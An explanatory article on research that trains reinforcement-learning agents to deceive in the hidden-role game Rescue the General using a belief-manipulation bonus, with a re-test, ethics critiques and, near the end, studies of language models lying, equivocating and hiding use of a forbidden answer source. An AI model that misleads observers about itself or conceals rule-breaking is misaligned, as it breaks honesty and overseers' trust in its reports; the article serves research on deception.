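# How reinforcement-learning agents were trained to deceive in the hidden-role game Rescue the General

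## What is Rescue the General, and what was the study meant to test?

Rescue the General (RTG) is a computer game that three Australian researchers built to study deception between artificial agents. Its players belong to secret teams, and most of them have to work out who is on their side from behaviour alone. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained neural networks to play it. The player on the hostile team could learn to mislead the others about its team, and did better in the game as a result, when its training included a bonus for actions that should make an observer doubt its true team. Hostile players trained without the bonus did not learn to deceive.

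Matthew Aitchison and Penny Sweetser worked at the Australian National University, and Lyndon Benke at the Defence Science and Technology Group, part of Australia's Department of Defence. They presented the paper on 19 August 2021 at DeceptAI (2021), a workshop on deceptive AI where each submission was to get at least two reviewers, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in September 2022, so later authors date it to either year. The work was funded by Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making, a programme that Defence ran jointly with the Office of National Intelligence. The programme was small. Individuals could receive up to $20,000 for a three-month project, according to its launch notice, Defence Science and Technology Group's *AI experts called on to give Defence decision-making edge* (2020), and the whole budget was about $5 million, according to Defence Science and Technology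 Group's *AI to enable military commanders to make better decisions, faster* (2021).

### Agents, policies and hidden roles

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called an agent, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many games adjusts itself to collect more reward. The result is a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. In RTG the policy is a neural network. Nobody programs the network to follow a stranger or keep away from one, so if it reliably does either, the most likely explanation is that doing so led to more reward during training.

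Several agents learn at the same time in RTG, which makes the problem harder. Each agent's policy keeps changing, so a trick that works early in training may fail once the other agents have adapted to it. The game is also partially observable, which means that no agent sees the whole state of play, much as a poker player can't see the other players' cards.

Hidden-role games, such as the party game Mafia (also called Werewolf) and the video game Among Us, add uncertainty about who is on which side. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, describe a common pattern in which players take on teams and roles that not everyone knows, then try to deduce each other's roles while some try to hide their own. Usually one team starts with more information. In the formal model of Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, the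 members of one team know everyone's allegiance and the other team has to work it out. The informed team is typically the minority. RTG follows this pattern only loosely, since it has a third team with its own goals.

### The rules of the Rescue scenario

The game comes in several versions. The main experiment used the Rescue scenario, in which six soldiers move around a map of 32 by 32 tiles.

| Team | Players | Aim | Range of sight | Sees the roles of players in view |
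|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | Find and kill the general | 6 tiles, but only 3 for spotting the general | Yes |
| Green | 1 | Harvest trees | 5 tiles | No |
| Blue | 4 | Rescue the general | 5 tiles | No |

Blue has the most players, but its task is awkward because dragging the general to safety takes two players. A blue soldier has to choose a partner without seeing which team the other soldiers are on. Green is neutral in the fight over the general. The game stops after 500 turns if neither red nor blue has succeeded.

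The rewards for red and blue pull in opposite directions:

| How the game ends | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red kills the general | gains | loses |
| Blue rescues the general | loses | gains |
| 500 turns run out | +5 | −5 |

A timeout is a good result for red, which does not have to kill the general to come out ahead. Red can hang back, get in the way, or keep blue players unsure of each other until time runs out. Hiding and stalling are therefore useful even when they do not help red reach the general, and a higher score for red does not by itself show whether it killed the general or ran out the clock.

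Agents can see only a small part of the map. A square window reaching five tiles in every direction covers 121 of the 1,024 tiles (about 12 per cent), and one reaching six tiles covers 169 (about 17 per cent). *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026), which later used the game for experiments, describes an agent's observation as a 45-by-45-pixel colour image centred on the agent, showing the terrain and any nearby soldiers, bodies and projectiles. Based on this image, the agent picks one of ten actions. It can step or shoot in a direction, or use a general-purpose "act" command on something close by. A shot damages the first target in its path, within a certain range.

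The game has no chat, so players can influence what others think of them only by moving and shooting where others can see it. The designers first built a voting system, much like the meetings in Among Us where players accuse a suspect, but they dropped it from the experiments because the agents never learned to use it. The code for it still exists, and in the version that Sane and colleagues describe, a player standing near a dead body or a vote button can call a vote. Without voting in the experiments, a blue player that has worked out who is red cannot warn anyone, and each player's beliefs depend on what that player happened to see.

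By default in the Rescue scenario, red sees the role of every player in its view, while blue and green do not. Aitchison and colleagues write that no soldier knows the identity of any other, but the settings they list and their own account of the experiment contradict this. Red's advantage suits the genre, where the hostile minority usually knows who is who. Because there is only one red player, red already knows that everybody else is on another team. Seeing roles only helps it tell the green player from the four blue ones, and so know whose opinion of it matters. A blue player who knows the line-up but has seen nothing yet knows only that the five other soldiers include three blues, one green and one red.

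### How playing to win gives a role away

In a hypothetical game, a red player sees two blue soldiers six tiles away. Blue players can see only five tiles, so these two cannot see red. Red could move closer and shoot, but it can see the general only from within three tiles, and blue players have good reason to go to the general eventually, so red follows them. When the two stop and then start moving slowly together, as if pulling something, red moves within three tiles, sees the general and fires.

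One of the blue players saw a soldier of unknown team appear at the edge of its view. This could have been a third blue coming to help, a green on its way to some trees, or a red. The soldier's first few steps revealed little, since any of the three might have walked that way. Then it passed a tree without stopping, which a green would seldom do. It also kept pace with the pair for some time without joining them, which is odd for a blue. When it fired at the general, it had to be red, because only red gains from that. If the game continued, this blue player would know which soldier to avoid or shoot, but its two teammates on the far side of the map would not.

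Red gave itself away by doing what its reward had trained it to do. Each role in RTG has a fixed goal, and training shapes the role's policy around that goal, so the roles come to behave differently. An observer with a fair idea of how each role behaves can then infer a player's role from its actions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, make the same point about an agent travelling to a secret destination. To keep an observer guessing, the agent has to stop the observer from working out the reward function behind its policy, or at least delay it. Military uses often motivate such work. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) introduces the problem with a commander moving troops.

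Liu and colleagues take deception to mean fostering or maintaining a false belief in someone else's mind. For red, this would mean behaving more like a blue player while others are looking, for instance by walking up to the pair as a helper would, or by holding fire until nobody else is near. Red loses turns by doing this, and may lose a clear shot. These losses are immediate, while the benefit comes later, and only if the blue players treat a suspect differently from a friend. An agent learning from the game's score alone might never discover that the benefit is worth the losses, so the researchers added a deception bonus to the score.

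### Why the authors wanted a new game

Much of the earlier research on deception between learning agents used signalling games, in which one player has private information and sends a signal, and a second player chooses how to respond. Such games are easy to analyse, but the deceiver has little to do beyond choosing a misleading signal. Aitchison and colleagues thought researchers could learn little about complex real-world problems from games this simple.

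The work they considered closest to their own went a step further. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice, who knows the goal of a task, while a second agent, Bob, has to infer the goal by watching her. Alice's training maximises

E[r] + β · I(A; G | S)

where E[r] is her expected reward and I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between her action A and the goal G in a given state S. This second term measures how much her actions give away. If it is zero, nobody can guess the goal from her actions any better than by chance. The number β sets how much the term counts and in which direction: a positive β teaches Alice to show her goal, a negative one to hide it. Alice never meets Bob in training and has no model of him, which makes the method cheap and general. It also means that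 she learns to be hard to read for observers in general, and has no way to plant a particular false belief in a particular observer. Strouse and colleagues tested the method in two simple games with one observer.

Research on hidden roles had advanced in a different direction, and an artificial agent could already reason well about teammates it had no reason to trust. Serrino and colleagues built DeepRole, an agent for the board game The Resistance: Avalon. Three of the five players are on the Resistance team, and the other two are spies who know each other. Players propose teams for missions, and everyone votes on them openly. Those who go on a mission then secretly choose whether it succeeds or fails, though Resistance members must choose success. DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. It combines this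 with a search through possible moves and with neural networks that it trained by playing against itself. In games on a public website, it did better than human players, both as a teammate and as an opponent.

In Avalon, however, nearly all the information is common to the whole table, as Aitchison and colleagues point out. When a mission fails, all five players learn at once that it failed and how many votes to fail there were, so a spy knows almost exactly what evidence the others hold. The Rescue scenario has fewer possible role assignments, with only 30 ways to give one red and one green role to six players. Its difficulty lies in working out who saw what. If red fires a shot far from everyone else, the other players learn nothing from it. If a blue player is there to see the shot, that player learns nearly everything, but the rest still learn nothing. Red can see a blue soldier five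 tiles away but not everything that soldier sees, because part of the soldier's view lies outside red's own.

A deceiver in RTG therefore has to estimate what another player can see before it can estimate what that player believes. Aitchison and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn to change another player's beliefs under those conditions, and whether doing so would improve its play.

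## How were the agents trained to mislead others?

Aitchison and colleagues calculated red's deception bonus after each of its actions, using a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM). The bonus is positive when the action should make an observer less sure that red is on the red team, and negative when it should make the observer more sure. The calculation depends on what the observer already believed, how it expects each team to play, and what it thinks red can see.

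### From an action to a bonus

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a belief when new evidence comes in. Suppose a blue player watches a soldier whose role it does not know. For each possible role z it holds a belief P(z). It also knows π_z(a | h), the probability that a soldier with that role would take action a after the history h, which is everything the soldier has seen so far. Once the soldier acts, blue's belief in role z becomes

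P(z) · π_z(a | h) / Σ_z′ π_z′(a | h) P(z′)

The sum below the line is the overall probability of the action, with each role weighted by how strongly blue believed in it. BBM uses only the soldier's true role. Dividing blue's new belief in that role by its old one gives the Bayes factor, which Sane and colleagues write in the same way in their account of BBM:

ρ = π_true(a | h) / Σ_z π_z(a | h) P(z)

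If ρ is 2, belief in the true role has doubled, and if it is 0.5, belief has halved. The deception bonus is −ln ρ, which is positive when ρ is below 1.

In an invented example, a blue player who has seen nothing yet is judging a soldier who is in fact red. The other five soldiers are one red, one green and three blues, so the player gives this soldier a 0.2 chance of being red, 0.2 of being green and 0.6 of being blue.

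| Red's action | Probability if red | If green | If blue | ρ | Bonus | Belief in red afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.57 | −1.27 | 0.71 |
| Walks to a tree | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.69 | 0.10 |

For the shot, the denominator is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.14, and 0.5 divided by 0.14 is about 3.57. The walk to the tree lowers blue's belief that the soldier is red from 0.2 to 0.1, lowers its belief that the soldier is a fellow blue from 0.6 to 0.3, and raises its belief that the soldier is green from 0.2 to 0.6. Red earns the same bonus for passing as a green as for passing as a blue, although a blue player looking for help with the general would treat the two very differently.

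Because the bonus is logarithmic, the bonuses from a run of actions sum to the logarithm of the ratio of the first belief to the last, provided each new belief becomes the starting point for the next step. Red therefore can't accumulate bonuses by repeatedly raising and then lowering blue's suspicion. Suppose red shoots and then walks to the tree. The walk now adds only 0.31, because blue already has good reason to suspect red, and it leaves blue's belief in red at 0.53. The total is about −0.97, which is log(0.2/0.53).

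Red earns no BBM bonus from an observer who is already certain that it is red, whatever red does next. With P(red) = 1, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so ρ is 1. Under Bayes' rule, nothing red does can change that observer's belief.

The formula scores one action at a time, which Sane and colleagues later criticised as myopic. However, the training algorithm adjusts red's policy to collect more reward over the rest of the game, including later bonuses.

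### What the observer thinks red can see

The formula uses the acting soldier's history h, which the observer has not seen, and the example skipped this difficulty. Aitchison and colleagues illustrate it with a red player shooting at the general. The shot is strong evidence of red's team to a blue player who knows that red can see the general. But a blue player who doesn't know the general is there, or doesn't think red has spotted it, sees only a soldier firing at nothing in particular.

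Suppose that a soldier of any role fires at apparently empty ground with probability 0.05. For the blue player who knows nothing about the general, ρ is then 1 and the bonus is 0. If blue instead uses the probabilities in the table, the same shot lowers red's reward by 1.27. Red sees and does the same thing in both cases, but blue's belief about what red sees is different.

Red therefore has to estimate what the observer thinks red has seen. Researchers call this second-order theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to model what another agent sees, wants or believes, and at second order the model includes the other agent's model of oneself. BBM assumes that red can do this reasonably well, that observers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that observers know the policy of each role.

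Within the experiment, it is fair to assume that the policies are known, because the agents train together and every player on a team follows the same policy, so there are only three to learn. The assumption would be much weaker against strangers. The assumption about Bayes' rule is harder to judge, because a blue player is a neural network that turns images into actions, and nobody programmed it to act on a calculated probability. Sane and colleagues, whose method also models observers as Bayesian, reply that an observer need not apply the rule, since the modelled belief only approximates what it is likely to infer. That defence also works for BBM, provided that blue players treat suspicious soldiers differently. Otherwise, red can collect bonuses without gaining anything in the game.

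Sane and colleagues also calculated how much error a poor second-order estimate can cause. They define ε as the largest gap, over all roles, between the logarithms of the true and estimated action probabilities. After k steps, the estimated belief can differ from the observer's ideal Bayesian belief by at most 2kε, summed over all roles. An ε of 0.1 means that the probabilities are off by up to about 10 per cent. The beliefs could then be off by 0.2 after one step and by 1.0 after five, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. This worst case matters more for methods that plan several steps ahead than for BBM, which uses each estimate to score a single action.

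A method that needs less computation, which Sane and colleagues use in most of their own experiments, is to assume that the observer knows exactly what the agent sees. This works well when everyone has a similar view. It would fail in the shooting example because it would treat every observer as knowing about the general.

### Why the average bonus cannot stay above zero

The formula has a consequence that Aitchison and colleagues do not state. Suppose that the observer models red perfectly: it knows red's policy and knows what red has seen. Red's average bonus in a given situation is then the bonus for each possible action, weighted by how often red takes that action:

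Σ_a π_red(a | h) · (−log [π_red(a | h) / m(a)]) = −KL(π_red ‖ m)

Here m(a) is the sum in the denominator of the Bayes factor, which is the overall probability of the action to someone who does not know the role. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the average bonus is never above zero. This is true whatever the observer's starting belief, because P(z) changes m but no value of m can make the divergence negative.

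We can see what red can still achieve by adding a third action, "anything else", to the example, with probability 0.4 for red, 0.35 for green and 0.85 for blue. Red now tries different policies, and in every row the observer knows which one red is using.

| Red's policy | Shoots | Walks to a tree | Anything else | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays as before | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.37 |
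| Copies green | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| Copies blue | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| Copies green a quarter of the time, blue otherwise | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.725 | 0 |

Red's best policy is to act like a randomly chosen soldier from the other two teams. There are three blues for every green among the soldiers this observer might be looking at, so red should mix their behaviour in the same proportion. Its actions then carry no information about its role, and the average bonus rises from −0.37 to zero. Because this is an improvement, the bonus can train red to hide even if it never becomes positive on average.

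The average bonus can be positive only if the modelled observer mispredicts how red acts. If red's real policy is p and the observer predicts q, the average bonus is KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p ‖ m), which is positive when q predicts red's actions worse than the overall mixture m does. For example, if red switches to copying blue while the observer still predicts that it will shoot half the time, the average bonus rises to +0.43. It falls to −0.04 once the observer has learned red's new policy. Something like this can happen throughout training, because policies keep changing and predictions about them lag behind.

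A more durable source of error is the difference in what the players can see. Red can see the roles of nearby players and one tile further than a blue player, so it may act on things that the observer doesn't know it has seen. The observer may then predict red's actions badly even after a long time together. BBM also calculates the bonus from red's estimate of the observer's model, which may be inaccurate, so a positive average bonus might only reflect errors in that estimate rather than show that observers misjudge red.

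The economics paper *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) argues for a similar limit, that nobody can deceive an agent who perfectly understands its opponent's strategy. In its model, deception works because people judge others by their average behavior across many kinds of situation. In one example, honest people always make eye contact, while manipulative people do so only when something is at stake. If half of all people are honest and something is at stake in one meeting out of ten, someone who relies on these overall frequencies will believe that a person making eye contact is honest with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.91. But when something is at stake, everybody makes eye contact, so the correct probability is still 0.5. A blue player in RTG would make the same mistake if it learned how often red shoots overall, without separating the times when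 red can see the general.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines deception more broadly, as an action that leaves the other party with beliefs further from the truth than another available action would have. By this definition, a player with private information can deceive even someone whose beliefs about its strategy are accurate. The limit on the average bonus also allows this. In the top row of the table, red walks to a tree one time in ten and earns +0.69 when it does. Those walks leave the observer further from the truth, but red shoots half the time, and its shots reveal enough to keep the average below zero.

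### How the researchers turned the formula into training

Each agent uses one neural network, the policy module, to choose its actions and another, the deception module, to make the predictions needed for the bonus. The researchers trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, while limiting how much each update changes the policy.

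The researchers had the deception module directly predict how likely each action would be under each role, given the history that an observer attributes to red. With ten actions and three roles, this takes 30 numbers for each observer. BBM uses the history only to calculate these probabilities, so the module does not need to reconstruct the history itself. Doing so, as the formula literally requires, would mean predicting 6,075 numbers for every 45-by-45-pixel colour image in the history.

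The module also makes inverse predictions, which are estimates of what another agent is predicting about red. The researchers trained it to make these estimates by using the other agents' actual predictions as targets. For example, when red's module estimates what a blue player expects red to do, the target is the blue player's own prediction. No player would have this information in an ordinary match, but the researchers had access to every agent while the games were running.

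Predictions about players out of view are harder, and the researchers used only a 10 per cent sample of them. As a precedent, they cite Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), who gave agents extra reward for changing what other agents did in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent's own model of the others was used to estimate this effect. Agents received the reward only when the other agent was in view, because the model was more accurate then. Jaques and colleagues noted that this rule might encourage agents to stay close together.

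The raw bonus can also become very large. Belief in the true role can't rise above 1, so from a starting belief of 0.2 the bonus can't fall below log 0.2, about −1.61, but it has no upper limit. If the module wrongly gives an action a probability of 0.001 under red and 0.5 under the other roles, red receives a bonus of about 6 for a single step. Aitchison and colleagues clipped the bonus to cut off extreme values and normalised it to keep its scale steady. Sane and colleagues had a related problem with probabilities close to zero, and in some experiments they mixed a small uniform probability into each belief to prevent it.

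The bonus also had a warm-up of 10 million interactions with the game. An untrained deception module produces guesses, and red could otherwise learn to exploit its mistakes before it had learned to play. Jaques and colleagues were more gradual, increasing the weight of their influence reward over 20 million to 350 million steps. After these adjustments, the reward for red was

game reward + α · deception bonus

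with α set to 0.5. At this weight, the bonus made up about a quarter of red's reward, so most of the incentive still came from the game itself.

After training, the researchers discarded the deception module and kept only the policy module as the finished red agent. This agent receives no bonus and does not explicitly calculate what anyone believes. It may still respond to signs that a blue player is watching, because some actions earned more reward in those situations during training, when the bonus applied. Any such response is built into its action probabilities, and the agent does not need to represent a belief or a plan to change one.

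### How BBM differs from hiding information in general

BBM is closely related to the method Strouse and colleagues used to train Alice to hide her goal from Bob. They measure how much Alice reveals by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between her policy for her actual goal and her average policy over all goals. With roles in place of goals, this measure has the same form as BBM's average bonus when the observer's model is exact, but with the opposite sign. Strouse and colleagues penalise the information Alice reveals when she should hide her goal, which pushes her in the same direction as the deception bonus pushes red.

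But Strouse and colleagues weight their average over goals by how often each goal comes up, while BBM weights its average over roles by what a particular observer currently believes. BBM's bonus disappears once that observer is certain, whereas Alice is still penalized for revealing her goal even if Bob worked it out long ago.

They also use the information differently in training. Strouse and colleagues put the information term into the training objective, which gives the update rule for Alice two parts. One changes her action probabilities directly, so that she gives away less in her present state. The other adds the information term to her reward, which teaches her to reach states where she will give away less later. In BBM, Aitchison and colleagues add the bonus only to the reward, so red has to learn by trial and error which actions earn it. The signal is also likely to be noisier in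 BBM, which scores only the action red took, while Alice's information term covers every action she might have taken.

Alice's simpler method worked well in simple settings. On a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the two top corners, she learned to walk upwards for as long as she could before turning towards the correct one. Bob took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal than he did when her training encouraged her to reveal it. In a second game, Alice could take a longer route to pick up a master key that opened both doors. She learned to do so in about half of the training runs, giving up some reward to keep Bob uncertain.

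Bob could see everything Alice did, but each observer in RTG sees only part of the map. If the method of Strouse and colleagues were applied to RTG unchanged, it would penalise red for actions that could reveal its role, even when no one was close enough to see them.

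## Have later researchers confirmed the result, and what do they cite it for?

Sane and colleagues re-tested the deception bonus in May 2026 and did not reproduce the benefit to red. Red agents trained in RTG with the bonus won less often than those trained without it. However, the figures are noisy, and the set-up differs from the original in ways that could hide a gain. The re-test also did not measure the effect for which Aitchison and colleagues had the clearest evidence, that blue players became worse at identifying roles when red had trained with the bonus.

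### The results of the re-test

Sane and colleagues compared their own method, Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (D-BOS), with BBM and plain PPO. They tested all three in RTG, a five-player version of Avalon, and a coin-collecting game where one player is secretly either selfish or altruistic.

| Method | RTG: games won by red | Avalon: games won by the spies | Coin game: average return |
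|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 10.1% ± 4.2 | 34.3% ± 3.2 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 4.7% ± 1.1 | 24.3% ± 9.8 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, best variant | 20.5% ± 13.8 | 55.7% ± 4.8 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |

The ± figures are standard errors, which estimate how far an average would typically shift if the researchers repeated the training with new random numbers. In RTG, BBM trails PPO by 5.4 percentage points, but the standard error of that gap is about 4.3, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

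The same goes for Avalon, where the gap and its standard error are both about 10 points. The three BBM runs won 44, 15 and 14 per cent of their games, and the three PPO runs won 34, 29 and 40 per cent, so the best of the six runs used BBM. BBM came last in all three games, which is some reason to doubt that it helps but not enough to show that it "actively underperforms" PPO, as Sane and colleagues write.

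D-BOS's lead over PPO in RTG is even less certain, at 10.4 points with a standard error of about 14. Its lead in Avalon is much more certain, because the three runs of its best variant won 49, 53 and 65 per cent, more than any PPO or BBM run.

### How D-BOS differs from BBM

BBM rewards red for lowering an observer's belief in its true role, whether or not this helps red win. D-BOS instead learns which beliefs lead to reward. It keeps an estimate of what each observer believes about the agent's role, and trains a neural network to predict future game reward from those beliefs and the agent's current view. It then uses Bayes' rule to predict how the beliefs will change over the agent's next one, three or five actions, calculates how a small change in the policy would alter the predicted reward after those actions, and uses the result to correct the ordinary PPO update. The correction pushes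 the agent to hide its role if it does better when others mistake it, and to be open if it does better when allies recognise it.

Looking several steps ahead lets errors in the estimated beliefs build up, which can distort the correction, especially when the observer is nearly certain. In RTG, red won 18.5 per cent of games with one step of lookahead, 20.5 per cent with three and 6.6 per cent with five.

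D-BOS matters for the original study because its red agent receives no reward for deceiving. Aitchison and colleagues suggested that control red, which trained on the game's reward alone, may have failed to learn deception because it was worth less in this game than they expected, or because it was hard to discover. A D-BOS red that reliably won by hiding would favour the second explanation. The RTG result is too uncertain to establish that red wins reliably, and a win rate does not show whether red won by hiding.

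### Why the re-test is not a close replication

Both teams gave the bonus a weight of 0.5, but much else differed.

| | Original | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 300 million agent interactions, or 50 million game turns | 150 million "environment steps" |
| Games running in parallel | 512 | 64 |
| Measure of success | Red's average score | Share of games red won |
| Opponents in the evaluation | Players from all eight training runs, four with the bonus and four without | Players that had trained with that red |
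| Voting | Switched off | Included in the description of the game |

The length of training matters because, in the original study, the bonus raised red's score only at the end of training. Sane and colleagues trained for 150 million steps. Six agents act in every turn, so that is half the original training if they counted each agent's action as a step, or three times the original if they counted each turn. They logged progress in epochs of one million interactions, as Aitchison and colleagues did, which suggests they counted actions. If so, they stopped well before the point where the original gain appeared.

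The two measures of success can also give different results. In the original, red's average score rose from −8.71 without the bonus to −7.21 with it. Red scores 10 for killing the general, −10 if blue rescues the general and 5 if time runs out. If no game timed out, red's wins rose from about 6.5 to 14 per cent of games. But the higher score could also have come entirely from stalling, with timeouts rising from 8.6 to 18.6 per cent and red never killing the general. The re-test counts a killed general as a win for red, so if red learned to stall, it could match the full original gain in score without raising its win rate.

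The choice of opponents made the re-test harder for red. Half of the original opponents came from runs where red had no bonus, so they had never trained against a red that was rewarded for misleading them. In the re-test, red faced players that had already adapted to it. Observers who know red's policy are harder to fool, so the bonus might help only against opponents that haven't adapted. If voting was switched on, it would have made the re-test even harder, since blue players could act together against a suspect.

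The re-test may also have used a weaker form of BBM. In RTG, Sane and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that every observer knows exactly what red sees. If they did this for BBM as well as for D-BOS, their version of BBM lacked the second-order theory of mind central to the original method.

Sane and colleagues argue that BBM does poorly because an agent trained this way becomes so cautious that observers "easily detect it", but they don't report measuring detection. The bonus formula also discourages such caution. If cautious actions were more likely from red than from other players, the Bayes factor would be above 1 and the bonus would be negative. Red would then lose reward by being cautious, unless its estimate of the observer was wrong or out of date.

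Measurements from the original study also point the other way. Aitchison and colleagues compared how well blue's deception modules predicted other players' roles. The modules gave the true role an average probability of 0.617 when red had trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when red had trained without it. Repeating that measurement would have tested the explanation directly.

### Is BBM short-sighted?

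The criticism that BBM is myopic applies to its bonus, which scores one action at a time, but not to its training. Each turn of delay reduces a reward's weight in training by only 1 per cent, so a bonus 69 turns away still counts for half. A bonus of 1 that comes 30 turns later is worth about 0.74 now, so Red can learn to accept an immediate penalty of 0.5 to get it. Aitchison and colleagues put the bonus into the reward so that agents could account for later chances to deceive.

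A little algebra shows what red is working towards. Let b_t be an observer's belief in red's true role at turn t, and let L_t = −ln b_t, which is higher when the belief is lower. The bonus for one turn is L_{t+1} − L_t. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, and with the belief treated as fixed once the game ends, the discounted sum of all bonuses is

(1 − γ) · (L_1 + γL_2 + γ²L_3 + …) − L_0

The first part is a weighted average of L over all later turns. L_0 is the starting value, which red cannot change. Apart from the adjustments the researchers made to keep the bonus stable, red is therefore rewarded for keeping the observer's belief low over the rest of the game.

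The stronger criticism is that BBM always rewards an agent for misleading other players. The reward is the same for misleading a bystander as for misleading a blue player who is about to help rescue the general, if their beliefs fall by the same proportion. This matters less in Rescue than in games with allies, because red has no teammate who would benefit from recognising it.

### How two later papers use the study

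Sane and colleagues cite the study as the source of a baseline method and a test environment, and they state that BBM rewards deception. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, cite the study as an example of research that builds a deceptive system on purpose. Neither paper presents the study as evidence that agents start deceiving on their own.

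Starace and colleagues propose four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the biosafety levels for pathogen labs. They score each project from 1 to 4 on five criteria: how many ethical principles its misuse could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether the harm could be undone, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score sets the level. The RTG study scores 1 on all five. Level 4 includes a system that writes amendments to real bills in the US Congress and hides which company would benefit.

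They also rate BBM as having "near-zero ecological validity", meaning that it could hardly work in the natural settings where deception does harm. BBM needs a fixed set of roles, actions that others can observe, and opponents whose beliefs it can model as probabilities. The rating is fair for the finished agent, which can only view images of RTG and choose among ten game actions.

The training method is easier to transfer, as Sane and colleagues showed by using it in Avalon and the coin game. Starace and colleagues place work at level 2 partly because its process could transfer even if the trained system could not. By that standard, BBM arguably belongs at level 2, although both new settings were also small games with fixed roles.

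Their account of the study contains two mistakes. They describe an agent that uses Bayesian inference during play to predict how each possible action would change its opponents' beliefs, but the researchers used such predictions only to calculate the bonus, and discarded the module that made them after training. The description also leaves out the bonus, so a reader would not learn that red changed its behaviour because the researchers rewarded it for misleading others. The second mistake is in the vulnerability score, which Starace and colleagues justify by saying that participants must give informed consent, although every player in the study was a program.

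### Do the agents meet a definition of deception?

Starace and colleagues selected only systems that, in their view, meet a definition by Francis Ward and colleagues. Under this definition, an agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

Belief and intention are defined here by how the agent behaves. An agent believes φ if it acts as though φ is true and would act differently if it observed that φ was false. It intends an effect if that effect is its reason for choosing one policy over another. One way to check is to suppose the effect was guaranteed anyway. If another policy would then have served the agent just as well, the effect was intentional.

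Let φ be "this soldier is not red". Red players trained with the bonus clearly meet the third condition, because the network has a separate set of action probabilities for each role and red players act on the set for their own team.

The second condition is harder to establish. Blue's predictions of other players' roles got worse, but the deception module made those predictions, and it shares no weights with the network that chooses blue's actions. So a wrong prediction does not show that blue acted on a false belief. Blue may also have been unsure rather than wrong, and a player who has no idea who is red has not been deceived in this sense. Comparing how blue treats a red player before and after that player reveals its role would give better evidence. If blue shoots at exposed reds but treats a disguised one like a teammate, it is acting on a false belief.

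The first condition raises a different problem, because red earns the deception bonus by lowering an estimated belief, even if blue doesn't change how it plays. Only the game's reward gives red a reason to influence blue's actions. Starace and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for intention in a system's design, so the researchers' purpose in building BBM counts as the agent's intention.

The green player might fit the definition better than red does. Green received no deception bonus, yet its behaviour became more misleading during training. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass as green, blue had become hostile to apparent greens, and green learned to look like something else to survive. If they are right, green misled blue because of the effect on blue's actions, as the first condition requires. They did not test this explanation.

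### Language models that deceive without a deception reward

More recent work on language models shows that deception does not always need its own reward. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models for task success and write that this raised deception to nearly 100 per cent on all tasks. Their figures support this most clearly for a question-answering task, where use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1 per cent to at least 99.7 per cent. However, the models hid this use in only 5 to 15 per cent of cases, and in a role-playing task deception fell in two of the three models. The models also only had to consult the forbidden source to get the right answer, whereas Red had to give up useful turns to maintain a disguise that might not help until much later.

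Another hidden-role game, Among Us, offers a closer comparison. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games between copies of the language model Llama 3.2. They told the models their roles and the rules but did not reward them for deceiving. Of the statements they classed as deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocation (vague or noncommittal language) and 2.2 per cent were outright falsehoods. Neither kind was reliably linked to winning. Milkowski and Weninger caution that a model may be vague without intending to mislead, because its training favoured safe, plausible answers.

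Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, found almost the reverse mix in a three-dimensional version of Among Us built in Minecraft. In 192 games between models that process both images and text, they counted 4,124 false claims by impostors and only 62 cases of equivocation. Part of the difference may come from the models and how each team sorted statements. Half of the impostor set-ups also included instructions on how to deceive, with worked examples.

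Players in this version of the game can also mislead others through movement and action, the kind of deception that RTG depends on. In a second experiment, where the instructions contained only the rules and the player's role, the three most successful models pretended to do a crew member's tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. The deception bonus likewise encourages red to pass as a harmless player. But in the first experiment, faking tasks had almost no correlation with winning. Killing when nobody was watching had the strongest correlation, partly because impostors can win by killing enough of the crew.

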